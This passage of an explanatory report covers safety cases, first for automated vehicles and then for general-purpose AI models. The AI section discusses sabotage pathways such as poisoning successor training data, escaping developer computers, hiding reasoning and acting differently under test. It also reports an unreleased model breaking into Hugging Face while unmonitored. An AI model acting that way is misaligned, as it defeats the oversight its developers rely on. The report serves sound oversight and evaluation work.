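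The two cases differ in other important ways. Haddon-Cave had two years and hindsight to establish what went wrong with the Nimrod. No inquiry has found that RDW missed a dangerous fault, and its staff tested the system they approved. Other authorities have raised objections before the vote, and Tesla has changed the system's name and faces demands for further changes. The Nimrod's safety case received much less challenge in four years.

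If the first review missed a serious fault, eleven more countries that accept its result without checking will miss the fault too. A second review helps much less if it relies on the same data from the manufacturer, just as the shuttle's track test and simulation added little to each other because both assumed the same walking speed. A second authority therefore gains most by collecting some evidence itself, even if it collects much less than the first.

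A receiving authority doesn't have to repeat the whole review. It could start by asking the first authority which problems are still open, which of those could kill somebody, and who has checked the answers against the real vehicle. The ministry should have asked BAE Systems the same questions. The receiving authority could then spend a few weeks on conditions that differ in its own country. For Tesla's system in Sweden, those might include frozen roads and local speed-limit signs. If the hypothetical shuttle's approval reached a second country, officials there could test whether the shuttle still detects a child in a snowsuit at one of their own crossings.

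## Keeping the case true after approval

If Tesla changes its software before the December vote, officials in other countries will at least know something has changed. But once a vehicle is in service, its safety case can become false even if the developer does not change the vehicle.

| What changes | Example on the campus | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The developer installs a retrained detector | The miss rate, and every claim that depends on reaction time |
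| Route | The shuttle starts to serve the sports hall | The hazards and all the goals, at each new crossing |
| Traffic | Students take up electric scooters | The detection trials, which used pedestrians and wheelchair users |
| Belief about an assumption | Logs show the camera and lidar losing the same people | The combined miss rate |

Some effects are indirect. Suppose the retrained detector misses fewer people but takes 0.1 seconds longer to process an image. From 25 km/h, the shuttle now needs 12.7 metres to stop instead of 12, which hardly matters when it detects somebody 20 metres away. But from 10 km/h, the stopping distance grows from about 2.75 metres to 3.03, so Goal 3.2, which requires the shuttle to stop within three metres, is now false.

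Whatever the change, somebody has to do four things:

1. Find the affected claims, by following the links from the changed part up to the top claim and across to anything else that uses the same figure.
2. Decide whether the shuttle may keep running, may run only under tighter limits, or must stop.
3. Tell the authority what changed, which claims are in doubt and what the operator has done about it.
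4. Revise the case, with new evidence where the old evidence no longer applies.

For a planned change, such as a software update, the developer can finish all four steps before installing anything, while the old version keeps running. When the developer discovers that an assumption is false, the shuttle is already on the road, so the second step cannot wait for a full analysis. The developer should name in advance who will make that decision, preferably someone other than the manager responsible for keeping the service running.

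### Indicators tied to single claims

The developer finds out about false assumptions mainly through safety performance indicators, the measurements with thresholds that Wagner and Carlan recommend. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a paper on these indicators, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, to the UN working group. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count precursors such as near misses.

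The Commission's researchers tested several indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front was best at telling crashes from normal driving. It scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

A good safety indicator might catch 80% of dangerous moments and wrongly flag 20% of ordinary ones. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, only about one alarm in 2,500 is real. The indicator could still show that a fleet is following other vehicles more closely than it did last month, but the developer could not tell from it which claim in the case had failed.

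To keep the case true after approval, the developer needs an indicator for each important claim. Braking is easy to monitor because the shuttle can record every full stop from 25 km/h and report any that takes more than ten metres after the order to brake. Detection is harder because the shuttle cannot log people it never detects, only those it first detects at less than 20 metres. The developer therefore also needs an independent record, such as footage from a camera on a lamp post.

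Rare events also take a long time to count. If the shuttle stops for 200 people a day and detects one in 1,000 of them late, it will log about five late detections in 25 days. An alarm set at ten late detections would go off by chance in about 3% of such periods. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off only 54% of the time, so the developer could easily go a month or more without noticing. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms.

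### Cases that update from operating data

In a dynamic assurance case, software feeds operating data into the case and changes the status of the claims that depend on that data. This requires storing the case as a linked computer model, as in Wei and colleagues' ACCESS method, because software cannot update a claim in a PDF.

For the detector, the software could add each day's approaches to the 3,000 clean trials. After 2,000 approaches with one late detection, the total is one late detection in 5,000. The 95% upper limit is about 4.7/5,000, or 0.95 in 1,000, so Goal 2.1 still holds. A second late detection would raise the limit to about 6.3/5,000, or 1.26 in 1,000. The software would mark Goal 2.1 as unsupported, then Goal 2 and Goal 1 above it, and alert the person who decides whether the shuttle runs.

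This calculation is valid only for one version of the detector, under similar conditions, and with complete logs from the shuttle. Software can recalculate a figure in the case but cannot detect that the case lacks a claim about scooters.

It is sensible to let the software tighten limits on its own but not relax them. If it wrongly keeps the shuttle in the depot for a morning, some students have to walk, but if it wrongly raises the speed limit near the crossing after a quiet month, somebody could be injured before anyone reviews the decision.

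### When the number of pedestrians rises

Suppose the developer's argument for accepting the remaining risk assumes that the shuttle has to stop for no more than 200 people a day, which allows one late or missed detection every five days on average. The developer checks this assumption with a weekly count and sets the threshold at 1,250 people over five weekdays, because ordinary variation would rarely push the total that far above the assumed maximum of 1,000.

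In late September the university opens a canteen opposite the crossing. The next weekly count is 2,500 people, or 500 a day, of whom 320 cross between noon and 2 pm. The same detector could now be late or fail once every two days.

Counting people separately overstates the danger in one way, because the shuttle stops for a whole group if it detects any one of them. But people in a group also hide each other, and none of the 3,000 trials had more than three people on the crossing at once. The crowd therefore casts doubt on both the miss rate in Goal 2.1 and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The braking claims are unaffected, because the brakes work the same regardless of crowd size.

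That evening the operator narrows the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude noon to 2 pm on weekdays. This leaves about 180 people a day, which is within the original assumption, and avoids the densest crowds. The next morning the operator sends the authority the counts, the new hours and the list of claims under review. It also has someone count people at the crossing by hand for a day, because the weekly count comes from the shuttle's own detector, which may miss people hidden behind others in a crowd.

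The developer then has to revise the case. It could run new trials with groups of ten or more and argue for a higher pedestrian limit, ask the university to install signals at the crossing, or make the lunchtime restriction permanent. While the restriction applies, the context box under Goal 1 and the notice at the shuttle stop should both include the new hours.

### Reporting duties in UN Regulation No. 185

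In this example the operator tells the authority voluntarily and early. UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, requires the manufacturer to monitor and report. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists continuous in-service monitoring and a data storage system in each vehicle among the regulation's requirements.

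Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, described three levels of reporting in comments on the draft of the parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR).

| Report | What it covers | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Critical occurrences | The shuttle injures a pedestrian |
| Short-term report | Significant and critical occurrences | The shuttle hits a bollard and a lorry tows it away |
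| Periodic report | Broader trends in operation | Late detections become more common over the winter |

Consumer Reports asked for "timely" notification without specifying a number of days, so a manufacturer has to take its exact deadlines from the regulation's text. For comparison, an American federal order already requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, the deadline is five calendar days for specified crashes and the 15th of the following month for other incidents and updates. A crash counts if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before it and it resulted in, for example, a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag.

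The definitions of reportable events are disputed. In the draft GTR, they depended partly on whether somebody needed medical attention or a vehicle needed towing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy could meet the first threshold. It also argued that minor damage to a sensor can make an automated vehicle undrivable, so the need for towing is a poor sign of a serious crash. The alliance preferred the thresholds in the American order, partly because its members already report under them.

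Both objections are reasonable, but a threshold based only on serious harm has a worse fault because it would leave out the shuttle's lunchtime crowd and any other failed assumption that has not yet hurt anybody. Periodic reports could cover these cases if authorities ask for trends in individual claims as well as totals.

Consumer Reports also wanted each crash report to record whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether a relevant part had failed and whether somebody was assisting remotely, and it asked for the number of miles driven with the system engaged. Without the mileage, an authority that sees six hard stops in October after three in September cannot tell whether the shuttle got worse or drove twice as far.

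These duties may still change. In September 2026 Britain listed open questions about what a manufacturer must record and report after a vehicle stops itself because of a fault or because it has left its ODD. In October the Commission submitted candidate amendments on in-service monitoring and reporting.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

A company can have good crash figures and still have a vehicle that fails in a particular situation. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. Potter also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying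 to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them.

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Its rates could be lower despite the closure incidents, but that would not resolve the DMV's concern.

An average over all roads can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a driverless fleet has 82% fewer. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would have 270 such crashes and the fleet about 49. Now suppose one mile in 10,000, or 27,000 miles in all, runs past a construction closure. Human drivers would average about 0.03 injury crashes over that distance. Driverless cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers near closures would average 0.27, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. Injury crash counts also leave out incidents without a collision.

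One clear counterexample disproves a claim such as "The vehicle does not enter a closed road," even if the fleet injures very few people elsewhere. An indicator tied to that claim would count entries into closed roads, with a threshold of one. However, a few cars entering a construction closure do not show that the fleet is more dangerous overall than human drivers.

The DMV was similarly specific in its response, restricting Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits only for freeways. Waymo's cars continued to serve city streets, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo went further than the order and paused freeway rides nationwide. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*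 (2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. The wider pause was prudent because a fault in recognising closures would also affect cars outside California.

### Following frequent updates

To lift a restriction like this one, an authority has to judge a fix, which is usually new software. If every update needed a complete review, developers would send fewer updates, and vehicles would run for months with faults that developers had already fixed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that extensive documentation can slow development in this way, and asked that small changes to the ODD not require full recertification.

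The authority could instead ask for a short statement with each update. The statement would name the affected claims, link to the new evidence and explain why the other claims still hold. A change to the passenger display might need only one line. A change to the detector would need new trials and perhaps an independent assessor, and a new route would need its own review.

This depends on the developer classifying its updates honestly, so the authority should check some at random. Suppose the developer releases 26 updates a year and the authority examines five. If the developer misclassifies one update as minor, the authority has a 19% chance of finding it. If the developer misclassifies six, the authority has a 76% chance of finding at least one.

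Small changes can also add up. The detector's extra 0.1 seconds could come from five updates that each add 0.02 seconds. None would look important, but the fifth would push the stopping distance at 10 km/h past three metres. Each statement should therefore compare the new version with both the previous version and the one the authority last reviewed in full.

The Netherlands proposed another approach, an "AI Management System", to the UN group on AI in October 2026. Its rules would cover how a manufacturer collects data, trains and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal is meant to avoid re-approving each model update. Auditing a process once takes much less work than reviewing 26 detectors, but a well-run process can still produce a bad detector. An authority could reduce that risk by keeping a private set of simulated scenarios,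 including ones that caused trouble before, and running every new version through them.

AAMVA, the association of US motor vehicle administrators, asked for periodic updates to safety cases based on operating data, and for a shared international database where manufacturers would record software updates and the reasons for them. It also suggested graduated responses to violations, from notifying the manufacturer to temporarily restricting operation. An authority that can only grant or withdraw approval may hesitate to act on a doubt about one crossing at lunchtime, because withdrawing approval would close the whole service.

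### Testing on the public

A serious objection to monitoring after approval is that an indicator can show a claim is false only after the vehicle has met the relevant situation on a public road, among people who never agreed to take part. For this reason, Eriksson describes the public as subjects of a continuing experiment.

Some evidence can only be gathered once the shuttle is in service, but developers should use a test track wherever it can provide the evidence. They can stage a construction closure with cones and a parked lorry, or put ten people on a crossing, before any passenger boards. Monitoring is easier to defend for questions that track tests cannot settle, such as how students change their behaviour once they are used to the shuttle.

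The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that the US federal regulator should concentrate on oversight after deployment, because no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR envisages. In contrast, Consumer Reports told the same consultation that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". The shortage of assessors is real, but compensating for it with more monitoring shifts risk to people on the street.

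The number of people exposed also depends on fleet size and response time. Suppose an update introduces a fault that endangers one in 10,000 of the people a shuttle has to stop for, and the operator needs five days after the first incident to find the cause and halt the service. Twenty shuttles, each stopping for 200 people a day, would endanger about two more people in those five days. With one shuttle, the expected number is 0.1. The developer should install each update on one shuttle first, and the operator should be able to stop the others within the hour, before anybody knows the cause.

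## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Some developers of general-purpose AI models have begun to write documents that resemble safety cases. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Developers replace them every few months. They are most concerned about harms such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that work against the people who run them.

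Two papers from 2024 gave developers a starting point. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it would not cause one even if it could. For models far more capable than people, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which the case holds. The objectives and scope correspond to the top claim and context in a vehicle's case.

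Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could start with inability arguments, because developers already tested models for dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model fails every test of skill at cyberattacks, its developer can argue that it adds little to the risk of cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) worked out this argument in detail, but concluded that a complete case covering every risk "does not seem feasible today". Developers also can't use an inability argument for a new model that passes the tests.

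### What model developers lack

| | Invented campus shuttle | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | One route, in daylight, on dry roads | Almost any request from any user, plus work inside the company |
| Hazards | A list that analysts can check by watching the crossing | Lists that each developer draws up, partly of harms nobody has seen |
| Operating record | Years of service with much the same design | Often a few months before a stronger model arrives |
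| Authority | Can refuse approval before sale | In the EU and the United States, no agency has to approve a safety case before release |

Approval before sale works for vehicles partly because a shuttle in a workshop endangers few people. But an AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

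Operating records are also harder to interpret. Suppose a developer searches a million records of its model's work and finds no attempt at sabotage. By the 3/*n* rule, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the model makes no more than three attempts per million tasks. But if the search detects only one attempt in ten, the limit rises to 30 per million. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

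### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) addresses the risk that the company's models would commit sabotage, defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. Anthropic described the report as practice for a commitment in its safety policy to explain, once a model passed a certain capability threshold, how it had reduced such risks to acceptable levels. The company had never written a complete case of this kind and knew of no other developer that had.

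Anthropic called the document a "risk report" because it estimated the existing risk but did not argue that the risk was within a limit set in advance. An official reviewing a vehicle's safety case can compare the remaining risk with an agreed criterion, such as the performance of a competent and careful driver. Readers of Anthropic's report had to decide for themselves whether a risk described as "very low, but not completely negligible" was low enough.

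The report concentrated on Claude Opus 4 and made three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models, escaping from the company's computers and distorting decisions in a major government. A vehicle's safety case similarly treats each hazard separately. But the same three general claims support the analysis of all nine, so an error in one claim would weaken the whole argument.

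METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report over about ten weeks. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says METR staff saw the unredacted text, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's tests of the model's behaviour. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant capability. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. METR planned to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by publication. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

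Claim 2 relies partly on people being able to read the reasoning the model writes out as it works. That reasoning is less trustworthy if training has pushed the model to make it look innocent. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

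| Claim | METR's view | A reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low | Agreed | The report should say which evidence would change the conclusion |
| Each of the nine pathways adds little risk | Agreed | For two pathways, Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of the sabotage |
| Claim 1, on complex tasks | Agreed | Combining 1,000 attempts might produce reliable work on hour-long tasks |
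| Claim 2, on hiding its reasoning | Mostly agreed | The model might pursue a bad goal without writing it down |
| Claim 3, on dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | The model might recognise tests without showing it |

METR listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, and thought none serious enough to overturn the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. One remaining objection was that Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick the model into breaking its rules as a sign of limited competence. METR thought this was almost irrelevant to how well the model handles complex tasks.

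METR accepted the conclusion partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, so its agreement does not extend to stronger models. It advised Anthropic to develop tests for models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic reviewed METR's text for confidential information before publication and made no changes.

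### Reports from 2026

Later reviews were less favourable in places. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, with some gaps in the analysis. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed the section of another Anthropic report on the catastrophic risk from AI systems that automate research and development. It questioned the use of a survey, since people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, and objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic's report covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

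In the latest review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covers, so it is useful for correcting the next report but too late to influence a decision about those models.

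The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic described the gain as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public version omitted this uncertainty, so it sounded more definite than Anthropic was.

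METR published its own assessment of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to say so and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take more of the conclusion on trust than in 2025, when the redactions were small.

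Other companies have taken part in similar work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to 卜淑情's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a colleague who did not help write the case to write a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, although the dissenter also works for OpenAI.

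### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work on developers' premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

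In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms for the others.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Arrangement |
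|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
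| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's terms allow its staff to talk to OpenAI's researchers, but not to publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

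These terms are narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with his pledge of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but also criticizes them as narrower than promised, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

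### What governments see

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before putting it on the market. The report must explain why the systemic risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The main difference from type approval is that the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released.

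American arrangements impose no similar duty. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so the accord does not itself give officials a safety case. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Such access lets officials test a model but does not give them the developer's argument for why the results are good enough.

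### Does the method transfer?

Buhl and colleagues argue that it does, because developers can choose whatever evidence suits a new system and because writing out the argument exposes weak points. The exchange over Opus 4 supports the second reason, since METR's request for details led Anthropic to correct an assumption about its own training.

OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A model developer may not know which new abilities to test for, whereas a vehicle developer can at least retest the brakes after changing them.

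*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers at a British doctoral training centre, takes a middle position. It proposes rebuilding safety cases on the methods of established safety engineering, and tries this on a case about dangerous weapons and models that only appear to share their developers' aims. Reviewing safety cases also requires qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that few auditing organisations are qualified, but notes that demand for product testing eventually produced competent laboratories. It recommends that auditors read companies' internal safety cases together with the raw test results.

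Safety cases are easiest to apply to a general-purpose model when its use is narrow. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise referral letters can define the operating conditions, list hazards such as a missing allergy, and count errors for a year. Its safety case would look much like the shuttle's. The model's developer cannot rely on that case, because other customers use the same model to write software and the developer's own staff may be using it to build its successor.
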